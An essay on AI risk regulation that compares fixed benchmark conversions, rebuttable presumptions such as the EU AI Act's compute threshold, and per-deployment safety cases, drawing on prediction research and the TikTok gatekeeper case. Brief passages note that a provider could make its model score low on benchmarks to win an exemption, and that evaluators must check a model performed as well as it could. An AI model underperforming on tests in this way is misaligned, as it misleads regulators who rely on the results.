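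The two states' laws have the same logical form as a fixed conversion, because passing the computing-power threshold has a consequence whatever else anyone knows about the model. Drink-driving laws that define the offence by a breath reading alone also have this form. However, computing power is a different proxy from a benchmark score, and neither state converts it into a probability of harm.

California's legislators acknowledge in the law's opening findings that models their threshold excludes, whether from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. To address this, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training or deployment that the law covered them, how simple the test is, and whether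 outsiders could verify the answer. These are much the same advantages that a fixed conversion has. Any change the legislature then makes to the threshold applies to every company.

These laws give only modest support for a fixed conversion, because passing the threshold has mild consequences. A company whose harmless model passes it has to publish some extra documents, but can still release the model. A regulator that blocked releases based on benchmark scores would do much more damage with each mistake, so it would need a more accurate proxy.

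California uses its fixed threshold, a number of operations, to decide which companies must produce case-specific evidence. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of their own models and review whether their safeguards are adequate. Nobody treats the number of operations as the result of those assessments.

### Human judgement against formulas

Whether regulators should make exceptions depends partly on how well people recognise them, which psychologists have studied for decades. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which someone such as a psychologist makes a judgement from the information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information. About 20 studies had compared the methods by then, and Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical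 prediction*, a later review of his work, finds that this conclusion has held up extremely well.

In the largest test of the claim, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people in 6–16%. In many studies neither method had a large advantage, but this still favours formulas, because a formula that only matches an expert is much cheaper to use.

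Meehl argued that averages matter even for a single decision. A patient choosing between two operations will have only one of them, once, but should still care that 2% of patients die from the first and 20% from the second. If the patient knows nothing else that distinguishes their case, those percentages are the best guide available. The same reasoning applies to a company that calls averages irrelevant to its own unusual case.

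Sometimes people know something that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it and predict that he'll stay at home. The encyclopaedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that this is a strong reason to depart from the formula because the broken leg is an objective fact, an observer can be almost certain of it, and it's closely connected to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have information this clear, so they should rarely overrule a valid formula.

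The broken leg is the best argument for case-specific evidence and a demanding test of it. If a company runs its model only on computers with no outside connection and can show that no copy has left the building, its evidence is close to a broken leg, because criminals elsewhere can't use the model. A company that has trained its staff to spot suspicious customers has much weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many criminals the staff miss.

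The research on formulas also gives little support to a formula that contains only a benchmark score. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes informal and formal prediction as ways of combining data. The finding that formulas combine facts better than people do is no reason to leave facts out. If a company's access controls affect the risk, the research suggests adding them to the formula rather than weighing them by intuition.

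### What happens when people override a formula

Most of the studies that Grove and colleagues combined compare a person's predictions with a formula's. A regulator hearing a company's evidence would have the slightly different task of deciding whether to override the formula's answer. Researchers have studied such overrides directly in criminal justice, where officials use scores to predict who will reoffend.

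Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) examined a risk score, the LS/CMI, in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*. Assessors could replace the risk level it produced with their own. The unadjusted score was moderately accurate for sexual offenders. In a random pair of one offender who had reoffended and one who hadn't, the reoffender would have the higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 74% for violent reoffending and also for sexual reoffending.

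The assessors' overrides made the predictions less accurate. Assessors raised people's risk levels much more often than they lowered them, and accuracy fell most for sexual offenders, whose levels they raised too much. Wormith and colleagues also found that assessors' decisions reflected characteristics unrelated to the risk of reoffending.

Some of these assessors may have been thinking about how terrible another offence would be. Only 3.7% of the sexual offenders committed another sexual offence, but an assessor could reasonably worry more about a small chance of that than about a large chance of theft. If so, their mistake was to express the worry by raising the predicted probability. Evaluators of AI models can avoid this by estimating the probability of success separately from the harm per success, as SaferAI's method does.

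A larger study had similar results. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analysed records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones.

AI companies would nearly always ask for a lower figure, but only about one in 17 of the Ontario overrides lowered anyone's risk level, so the results are mostly evidence about excessive caution. The Ontario assessors also didn't have to prove anything to an outsider. A regulator could require a documented reason and have someone else check it, which might prevent many of the bad overrides. But a company asking for a lower figure has a financial interest in the answer, which the assessors did not.

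Judges also overrule formulas when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a method for estimating how accurate each judge's overrides were, even though nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than random.

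The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. So some people can recognise when case-specific evidence should override an algorithm. But this doesn't help a regulator much if it can't tell in advance which of its officials have that ability. The bail researchers could identify the better judges because they had many decisions by each judge and could observe what released defendants did. An AI regulator will make few decisions, and it may never learn whether a deployment it judged safe contributed to an attack.

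### Formulas with no outcomes behind them

This lack of outcomes is also the main difficulty with applying the research to AI. Researchers had usually fitted the formulas in these studies to known outcomes, or at least checked them against known outcomes. Wormith and colleagues, for example, could see which offenders had committed new crimes, whereas benchmark conversions are based only on experts' estimates.

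A benchmark conversion is therefore a record of human judgement, even though it looks like a formula. A regulator who overrides it with new evidence replaces the experts' earlier judgement about models in general with a later judgement about one model. Meehl's results don't directly show which judgement is better. The later one uses more information, but the regulator makes it under pressure from a company, and it may be inconsistent with the regulator's other decisions.

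Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who built on Meehl's work, provides the best reply on behalf of the conversion. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he showed that formulas can beat human judgement even if nobody has fitted them to outcomes. In one example, students predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight had a correlation of 0.60.

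In an even more relevant result, researchers built a formula to imitate the students. They estimated how much weight each student gave to each fact, then applied those weights consistently. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50, although the formula contained only the students' own opinions. It did better because it removed their inconsistency. A benchmark conversion could have the same advantage over the experts who produced it, since it always gives the same answer for the same score.

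Dawes's results mostly concern ranking, though. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change a correlation, so a formula can rank models well even if all its risk figures are ten times too high. Such a formula is good enough for deciding which of two models to investigate first, but not for deciding whether a model's risk is below a legal limit. In Murray and colleagues' cyber work, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, and consistency alone can't show which was closer to the truth.

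The gain in accuracy also came from combining several useful facts. A conversion that uses a single benchmark score has no weights to choose, and any conversion in which risk rises with the score will rank the models in the same order. That ranking is only as good as the benchmark, and Dawes's work gives no reason here to trust the experts' figures.

His work offers more support for a crude scorecard. An evaluator could give a deployment one point for a high benchmark score, one for being open to the public, one for letting the model run code, and one if its likely targets have weak defences. The evaluator needs to judge only whether each of these raises the risk, which is easier than judging by how much. Under this scorecard, the two companies from the opening example would no longer get the same rating, and neither could argue about how many points vetting deserves.

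But even the direction of a factor's effect on risk can be uncertain. A scorecard might add a point of risk if a model is open to the public. Companies such as Anthropic loosen the safeguards for vetted users, however, so if criminals could easily pass the vetting, the restricted version could be riskier and the point would be a mistake. Nobody can yet check this scorecard against crimes, as Dawes could check his equal weights against students' grades.

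Supporters of a fixed conversion can respond to broken-leg cases, where an unusual fact makes the conversion wrong, without relying on outcome data. If a certain kind of exception comes up often, such as a company restricting access, evaluators can add it to the conversion. If it's rare, ignoring it will lead to few mistakes. So regulators may not need to hear individual arguments often, as long as they're willing to revise the conversion.

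A rare exception can matter greatly, however, if the model is more dangerous than its score indicates. Suppose a regulator learns that criminals have found a reliable way around one model's safeguards and are using it to attack hospitals. Under a strictly fixed conversion, the regulator would have to keep the old figure until it could change the rule for everyone. The regulator could avoid this by allowing exceptions only to raise a figure. The conversion would no longer be strictly fixed, but companies still couldn't use their own evidence to get a lower figure.

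## The case for a default that evidence can displace

Someone who prefers a default accepts most of the argument for a fixed rule. The regulator still sets one conversion in advance and considers a company's own evidence only if the company objects. Toxicologists and banking regulators have long used default factors this way.

A default keeps costs low as long as most companies accept it. In the invented figures used earlier, a regulator spent $2.8 million on 40 decisions with a fixed conversion and $8.2 million on 40 separate assessments. If the regulator also held a full hearing for each company that objected, at $180,000 per hearing, five objections would raise the total for the fixed conversion to $3.7 million. Thirty would raise it to $8.2 million, the same as separate assessments. The regulator therefore has a reason to demand strong evidence, because that discourages companies with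 a weak case from objecting.

The company that objects to the default also has to produce the evidence, most of which it already holds. If that evidence is good, the company has a strong reason to submit it. The default continues to apply to any company that has no evidence to offer.

Companies with bad news have no such reason, so the regulator has to be careful where it sets the default. In the earlier example, ten deployments had the same score, but five had an uplift of two percentage points and five had eighteen. If the default is the average, ten, the five safer companies prove that their figure should be two, and the other five say nothing. The regulator's figures then average six, although the true average is ten. It could avoid this by setting the default at eighteen, so that only the safer companies have something to correct, or by gathering evidence itself to raise the figures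 of the riskier ones.

A default can also correct obvious mistakes without allowing many bad exceptions. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, where the conversion greatly overstated the risk of ten, a regulator that heard everyone's evidence made 11 mistakes, compared with ten under a fixed conversion. Suppose it had granted exceptions only in very clear cases, to five of the ten companies that deserved one and one of the 90 that didn't. It would have made six mistakes, only one of which underestimated a risk. This answers Schauer's worry about waiters and quiet dogs only if the regulator can recognise clear cases and keep to a strict standard when a company's expensive lawyers challenge it.

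### The presumption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has already written a default of this kind into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, if their general-purpose models present "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most advanced models that could have a large effect across the EU, for example on public health or security. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

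The European Commission's online copies of *Article 51* and *Article 52*, as consolidated in July 2026, set out how a model enters this category. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities (the presumed fact) if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (the basic fact). That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York.

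A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers often know this before training starts because they have to reserve the computers in advance. With the notification, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

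Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond before rejecting its arguments. The final decision has to include reasons. But the provider's duties begin when the model meets the legal condition, and presenting arguments doesn't suspend them, so a company can't use a hopeless objection to delay complying.

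If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then withdraw the exemption. This partly answers the objection that companies will disclose only what helps them, although somebody still has to find out what a company left out.

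Article 52 also lets the Commission act in the other direction, by designating a model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*), which include the model's size, its training data and computing power, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and how many people and businesses use it. The annex sets no threshold score for benchmarks, so the Commission weighs the scores alongside the other criteria.

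A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if new reasons have arisen since the decision. Article 52 doesn't give the same option to a provider that passed the computing threshold and failed to rebut the presumption.

### Benchmark scores as rebuttal evidence

The benchmark conversions that SaferAI studied use a benchmark score as the input, and a company objects with other evidence. The AI Act's rule uses computing power instead, and a benchmark score can be evidence against it. The European Commission expects a provider that disputes its model's capabilities to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe other factors that affect those capabilities, such as the model's design, training methods, expected tools, and the length of text it can handle at once.

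Allowing such evidence makes sense because computing power is only a rough guide to ability. A company might use a huge amount of computing on a training method that fails and end up with a mediocre model. Benchmark scores would then measure the model's ability much more directly than the number of operations would. By the same reasoning, a company trying to rebut a benchmark-based conversion would need evidence closer to actual harm than the benchmark is, such as an uplift study.

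The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is easier to defend than one trained with 20 times as many. And since "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, the level of ability that qualifies rises as those models improve. A provider whose argument fails for one model this year could therefore succeed two years later with a new model that is just as capable.

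If this happened often, the word "exceptionally" would no longer be accurate, because most models just above the threshold would be far behind the leaders. The default would then need replacing. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly from benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis to summarise scores on many benchmarks in a few numbers, so the Commission could compare models' general ability without relying on any single test.

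Companies usually want their models to do well on benchmarks, but a provider seeking an exemption based on low scores benefits if its model does badly. It could give the model poor tools or too few attempts and still report its scores accurately. A regulator would need to run the tests itself, or at least see exactly how the company ran them.

For some models, a default is obviously wrong. The European Commission has a similar default for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, which is that it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech meets both conditions because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. A model that doesn't meet the conditions can still count as general-purpose if it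 is good at a wide range of tasks.

The transcription model is close to Meehl's broken leg because its narrowness is easy to check and directly contradicts what the rule assumes. Systemic risk is harder to disprove. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that a provider may struggle to show that its model hasn't developed, and won't develop, unexpected abilities, and that the Commission has broad discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

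### Deployment conditions under the AI Act

The company in the opening example that vets its users probably couldn't use its vetting records to get an exemption. The European Commission's guidelines say that existing or planned measures to reduce a model's risk are not suitable grounds for one. In the Commission's view, a model with excellent safeguards still presents a systemic risk, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk. The provider can use the safeguards to meet that duty.

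This is sensible because the Commission uses the category to decide who must manage a risk. It therefore considers how large the risk would be before anyone managed it. If a company escaped the duties because it vetted its users carefully, it would no longer have a duty to keep vetting them. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model would consider the risk that remains after safeguards, so the vetting records should matter a great deal.

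But the act does take some account of deployment. The number of users is one of the criteria for designation, and *Recital 111*, part of the act's preamble, allows thresholds and benchmarks to take into account how a provider will release a model and how many people it may affect. The tools a model is expected to use are also relevant to its capabilities. A wide release can therefore help bring a model into the category, even though careful safeguards can't take it out. The guidelines leave open the possibility of arguing, on grounds other than safeguards, that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, but they give no example of an argument that would succeed.

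Unlike a fixed conversion, a default that evidence can displace could reward companies for paying for vetting. The AI Act's presumption doesn't offer that reward, at least not by removing the systemic-risk label.

There seems to be no public record of a provider trying to rebut the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it has received, so one couldn't tell from the list whether a missing model's provider had rebutted the presumption or the presumption never applied to it. Providers may also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, since a company seeking an exemption would normally have to prove that its expensive new model is well behind its competitors'.

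### TikTok and the Digital Markets Act

An older EU law with nearly the same wording has produced decisions and a court judgment. The Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are important routes for businesses to reach customers. A company must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a platform that is an important gateway, and have an entrenched position or be about to get one. The law presumes each of these from numbers:

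| What the law presumes | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a worldwide value of at least €75 billion; the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

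Under Article 3(5), a company that meets all the thresholds may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it "exceptionally" isn't a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject arguments that don't "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. If the arguments do, it can open a market investigation.

The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance accepted the numbers but argued that they were misleading because its EU turnover was low, most of its value came from its business in China, and many TikTok users also used other social networks. The General Court (2024), which hears challenges to Commission decisions, dismissed its case in July 2024.

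The court's reasoning was more favourable to case-specific evidence than its ruling was. It held that a company may use non-numerical arguments, provided they relate directly to one of the presumptions. The law's preamble mentions only one kind of evidence about an entrenched position, the number of years a company has met the user thresholds, but that number already triggers the presumption. The court reasoned that companies could never rebut the presumption if they could use no other evidence. Likewise, no one could rebut a benchmark conversion if the regulator refused to consider anything except the benchmark score, even if it called the conversion a default.

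The General Court also said that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that a presumption is in question, but does not have to disprove it conclusively. ByteDance thought that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation, but the court said that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a higher standard.

The court agreed with ByteDance that the Commission had made a legal mistake by dismissing the company's low EU turnover as irrelevant. The Commission had done so because ByteDance met the alternative threshold for worldwide value. The court said that low turnover wasn't enough by itself, but together with other evidence it might show that a company had only a limited presence in the EU. The mistake didn't change the outcome, because ByteDance's other evidence on the point had failed. For example, the court thought that ByteDance could use money it made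 in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe, and ByteDance hadn't shown that anything prevented this.

ByteDance's main problem was that its facts, even if true, did not support its conclusions. For instance, it argued that TikTok wasn't an important gateway because ByteDance lacked a large family of connected services like Meta's. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release about the judgment, notes that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. An AI company with perfect vetting records could lose in the same way if criminals turned out to be getting access anyway.

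Other companies have rebutted the presumptions. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal commentary on the appeal, reports that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its internet browser without an investigation, and accepted Apple's for iMessage and Microsoft's for Bing, Edge and its advertising service after investigating. Every company that reached an investigation avoided designation for the service investigated, although the browser company Opera has prompted a court challenge to the Microsoft outcome. The presumptions can therefore be rebutted despite the high standard of proof, but a company needs a strong case before the Commission will examine it closely.

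These examples are a better guide to the AI Act than the similar wording alone would suggest, because the European Commission borrowed more in its guidelines than lawmakers did in the act. Under the guidelines, a provider must manifestly call into question the presumption about its model's capabilities, though the word "manifestly" doesn't appear in Article 52. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the act authoritatively.

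Article 52 also has no equivalent of the market investigation. Suppose a provider's benchmark results raise serious questions about whether its model is advanced, but settling them would take more tests. A platform company in that position might get an investigation. The AI provider gets a chance to answer a draft rejection, and then the Commission must accept or reject its arguments. The provider's duties continue while the question remains unsettled.

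ByteDance has appealed, and the Court of Justice held a hearing on May 12, 2026, according to the Court's notice *Hearing*. The company argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, an easier one for getting an investigation and a harder one for avoiding designation. At the first stage, ByteDance said, a company has to rebut only the use of the presumption, not the designation itself. The Commission replied that there is a single test, and that the burden of proof stays with the company even during an investigation. Wolters Kluwer's commentary describes ByteDance's point about the first stage as reasonable, because a company has only one notification in which to present its evidence and can hardly foresee what it will need. But the commentary also says that ByteDance's reading would probably not lower the standard by much.

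Courthouse News reports that ByteDance's lawyers also accused the Commission of using the presumptions so aggressively that a law meant for entrenched giants was catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, which should stop platforms before they become untouchable. This dispute is partly about the rule itself, because if the thresholds are meant to catch fast-growing challengers, being one is no reason for an exception.

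On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. He agreed that the use of other social networks doesn't alone show that TikTok isn't an important gateway. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* says judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and should rule within months.

### When the developer decides

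AI developers also set thresholds for their own models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, used "indicative thresholds". OpenAI chose a score on an automated test in advance and treated any higher score as a sign that the model might have a dangerous capability. If a model exceeded the threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group could draw a conclusion from the existing evidence or ask for a "deep dive", such as specialist testing or a laboratory study.

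An indicative threshold is weaker than a rebuttable presumption. Under the AI Act, a model that passes the computing threshold is treated as having systemic risk if its provider offers no evidence to the contrary. Under OpenAI's policy, by contrast, a high score on a test was only a reason to investigate, and the group judged what the combined evidence meant. This saves money because the company runs expensive studies only on models that might need them. But if a test is so easy to fail that a dangerous model scores low, the company may never study that model closely.

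Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025. The company had used automated tests, probing by experts, and uplift studies to judge whether the model could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold, but it couldn't rule this out either. The AI Act's presumption treats uncertainty similarly, since a provider that can't show its model is an exception has to accept the duties.

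The obvious difference is that Anthropic both presented and judged the evidence. A company in this position can decide how many tests to run, which results to trust, and when it has seen enough. Even if each choice is reasonable, together they may lean towards releasing the model.

Developers reply that they know their models better than any outsider, and that no single score can settle a question this complicated. They also point to checks on their own decisions. OpenAI's advisory group made recommendations that the company's leaders could accept or reject, and the board could reverse the leaders' decision. Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards and invite outside experts to test some models before release.

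These checks make mistakes easier to spot, but the people who make the final decision still work for the company or sit on its board. Readers of a system card can criticise a weak argument, but they can't see a test that the company left out. ByteDance could challenge the Commission's decision in court, and the court found an error in it, but outsiders who disagree with an AI company's judgement about its own threshold usually have nowhere to appeal. The Opus 4 decision shows that a company can decide against its own convenience, but those safeguards didn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model. A company may find it harder to be cautious when that means not releasing a model at all.

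## The case for assessing each deployment separately

A fixed conversion and a default both begin with one risk figure for each score. People who prefer to assess each deployment separately think no such figure exists, because harm depends on the model, its users and its setting together. Suppose a model gets one drug dose in a hundred wrong. Few of those errors would reach a patient in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose, but most might reach a sick child whose parents use the model through an app at night. The model's score on a test of drug doses is the same in both places, and an average of the two risks would be too high for the hospital and too low for the app.

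Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar point about medical software in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In one evaluation, software accurately detected an eye disease caused by diabetes, judged against ophthalmologists' readings of the same photographs. Mukundan and colleagues accept this as evidence that the software can read photographs, but not that a particular clinic should use it to decide which patients to refer. The clinic may have blurrier images or different patients. This is a question of external validity, or whether a test result holds in the setting where people will rely on it.

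### Test prompts and real conversations

Cheng Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Many of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests or gives biased answers, whereas Cybench tests ability. The reviewers found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions and 68% tested single exchanges in isolation. They classified the benchmarks by hand and consider the exact counts indicative.

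A pass-fail proportion doesn't show how severe the failures are. A model that insults one user in a hundred gets the same score as a model that gives one user in a hundred a working recipe for poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels.

Tests of single exchanges also don't reliably predict how a model will behave in long conversations. If 1% of a model's replies were harmful and each reply were independent of the others, a 20-reply conversation would have an 18% chance of containing a harmful one. But replies depend on what came before, since a user can build on a small concession by the model or gradually change the subject. Single-exchange tests can't measure this effect, which matters much more for a companion chatbot than for a tool that answers one question at a time.

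Benchmark prompts may not resemble what users write. Yu and colleagues describe research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, including planning a real act and playing a role in a story. A games company would probably receive many more role-play prompts than a general chatbot provider, so a single score for both kinds of prompt might not fit either company.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that even a harm rate depends on both the model and how testers try to produce harmful answers, what they count as harmful, which threat they have in mind, and how they choose their prompts. Kaur then calculates how much an evaluator can learn from a benchmark of 520 prompts if none of them produces a harmful answer. This result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the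 odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

Whether such rare harms matter depends on the deployment. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000. A small business with ten queries a day would see one about every three years, while a platform with ten million queries a day would see 1,000 daily. A test with 520 benchmark prompts would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time, even if the prompts perfectly matched real queries. That result might be good enough for the small business, but the platform would learn very little from it.

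Some kinds of request are also much more common than others. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the proportion of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often people make that kind of request in WildChat, the record of real conversations. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. But 5.9% of WildChat queries concerned sexual content, compared with 0.8% for violence and extremism. On these figures, the model would respond to sexual requests in about 1.15% of all conversations' queries and to violent or extremist ones in 0.12%, a nearly tenfold difference. (Yu and colleagues appear to have swapped these two results in their summary table, where neither follows from the prevalence beside it. The longer table in their appendix is consistent.)

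WildChat isn't a representative sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and a homework app would get a different mix of requests than a tool for novelists. However, the adjustment doesn't change which of two models does better within a single category, so someone choosing between models for the same deployment can often use the original scores.

### Copyright liability at different scales

Yu and colleagues express the copyright risk mentioned earlier as a company's expected yearly liability:

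yearly liability = failure rate × share of relevant queries × chance of legal action × queries per year × damages per case

They apply this to GPT-4 Turbo on a medium-sized platform:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.6% | The model's HarmBench result for copyright requests inside jailbreaks |
| Share of relevant queries | 1% | Known jailbreak patterns in WildChat |
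| Chance of legal action | 0.2% | 3,944 US copyright lawsuits a year, compared with about 2 million takedown notices |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million | 1,000 daily users who make about ten queries each |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | A typical award among 202 in US cases from 2011 to 2020 |

Multiplying the inputs gives a liability of about $13,600 a year. Yu and colleagues get $10,000 because they round each input to a power or half-power of ten. If the platform had a million daily users instead of 1,000, and everything else stayed the same, including the model and its benchmark score, the liability would be about $13.6 million a year. With 100 users, it would be under $1,400.

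The dollar figures are very rough. Yu and colleagues couldn't find out what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so they counted all of them, which probably makes the estimate too high. But $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest awards. If the awards followed a bell curve on that scale, with the spread they report, the ordinary average and the expected liability would both be about 13 times higher. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration and say they aren't proposing a universal conversion from benchmark scores to harm.

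Supporters of a fixed conversion could reply that this formula is itself a general rule. A regulator could publish it, and every company could fill in its own number of queries. The example is a good objection to a conversion that uses only the score, but it doesn't show that each deployment needs a separate assessment.

The better objection is that the inputs affect one another. A platform with a million users is more visible to copyright lawyers than one with 1,000, so the chance of legal action may rise with the number of queries. A thousand times as many users could produce more than a thousand times the liability. Similarly, vetting may greatly reduce the risk from a model that can run code but do little to reduce the risk from one that only explains old attacks.

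A regulator could try to cover these interactions with a longer table. If it distinguished three levels of each of five deployment conditions, such as vetting and tools, the table would need 243 combinations. In SaferAI's ransomware exercise, each expert gave 50 estimates for a single set of conditions, so covering every combination would take 12,150 estimates from each expert. Many of the conditions probably don't interact much, and the regulator could concentrate on the few that do. But it would need to know which ones, and the table might still not cover a company's unusual deployment.

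### Equal failure rates in mental-health conversations

In their other main example, Yu and colleagues test how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. An AI model graded the responses, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 items the expert checked.

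Yu and colleagues then estimated how many such interactions each chatbot has. They started from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice, assumed how often they do so, and gave ChatGPT a 59% share and Claude 3%. This produced about 46,200 interactions a month for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude. They also estimated a "burden" that accounts for how serious each scenario is and how far the responses fall short. ChatGPT's burden was about 14 times Claude's, largely because of its much larger share.

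Yu and colleagues estimated exposure. They didn't count how many teenagers came to harm or measure the probability that a poor response would hurt someone. Some of their inputs also look unreliable. For example, they give Gemini a 10% share and 14,000 interactions a month, but a 10% share implies only about 7,800.

It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as dangerous as Claude Sonnet 5. A parent choosing a chatbot would care about the risk in each conversation, while a public health agency deciding which company to contact first would care about the total risk across all conversations. A fixed conversion could estimate the risk per conversation, and the agency could multiply that by the number of conversations.

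The burden per interaction also differs. ChatGPT has about 20 times as many interactions but only 14 times the burden, so on these figures Claude's burden per interaction is roughly one and a half times as high. Since both models fail 12.5% of the time, Claude's failures are apparently more severe on average. A conversion that used only the failure rate would therefore get even the risk per conversation wrong for at least one of them. An evaluator could fix this by making the benchmark score more detailed, without assessing each deployment separately.

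### Safety cases

An evaluator who gives up general conversions needs another way to reach a decision. The main candidate is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Safety Cases* that AI developers could use them to show decision-makers that their systems are safe.

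The first company in the opening example might claim that its model won't noticeably help criminals if only vetted security staff can use it. It could divide this into three smaller claims, each needing evidence: that criminals can't pass the vetting, that nobody can steal the model, and that the company would quickly catch a vetted user who misused it. For the first, the company might pay testers to apply with false documents and report how many got through. The second company can't use this argument, because anyone can use its model. It would have to show that its safeguards stop even determined users from misusing it.

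The benchmark score can still help determine which safety argument the developer can make. If a model fails even the easiest hacking tasks, its developer can argue that the model is too weak to help criminals, and the quality of the vetting hardly matters. If the model solves most of the tasks, the developer has to rely on its safeguards instead. The evaluator has to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the model performed as well as it could, but doesn't need a general figure for the harm that a given score implies.

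People disagree about whether a safety case should include a probability. Yu and colleagues cite an argument by Touzet and colleagues that safety cases aren't meant to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, so they can't replace risk models. In its sketches of possible AI safety cases, Anthropic says the conclusion should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. To calculate that limit, a company would probably need expert estimates like those in SaferAI's work, though it could ask experts about its own deployment.

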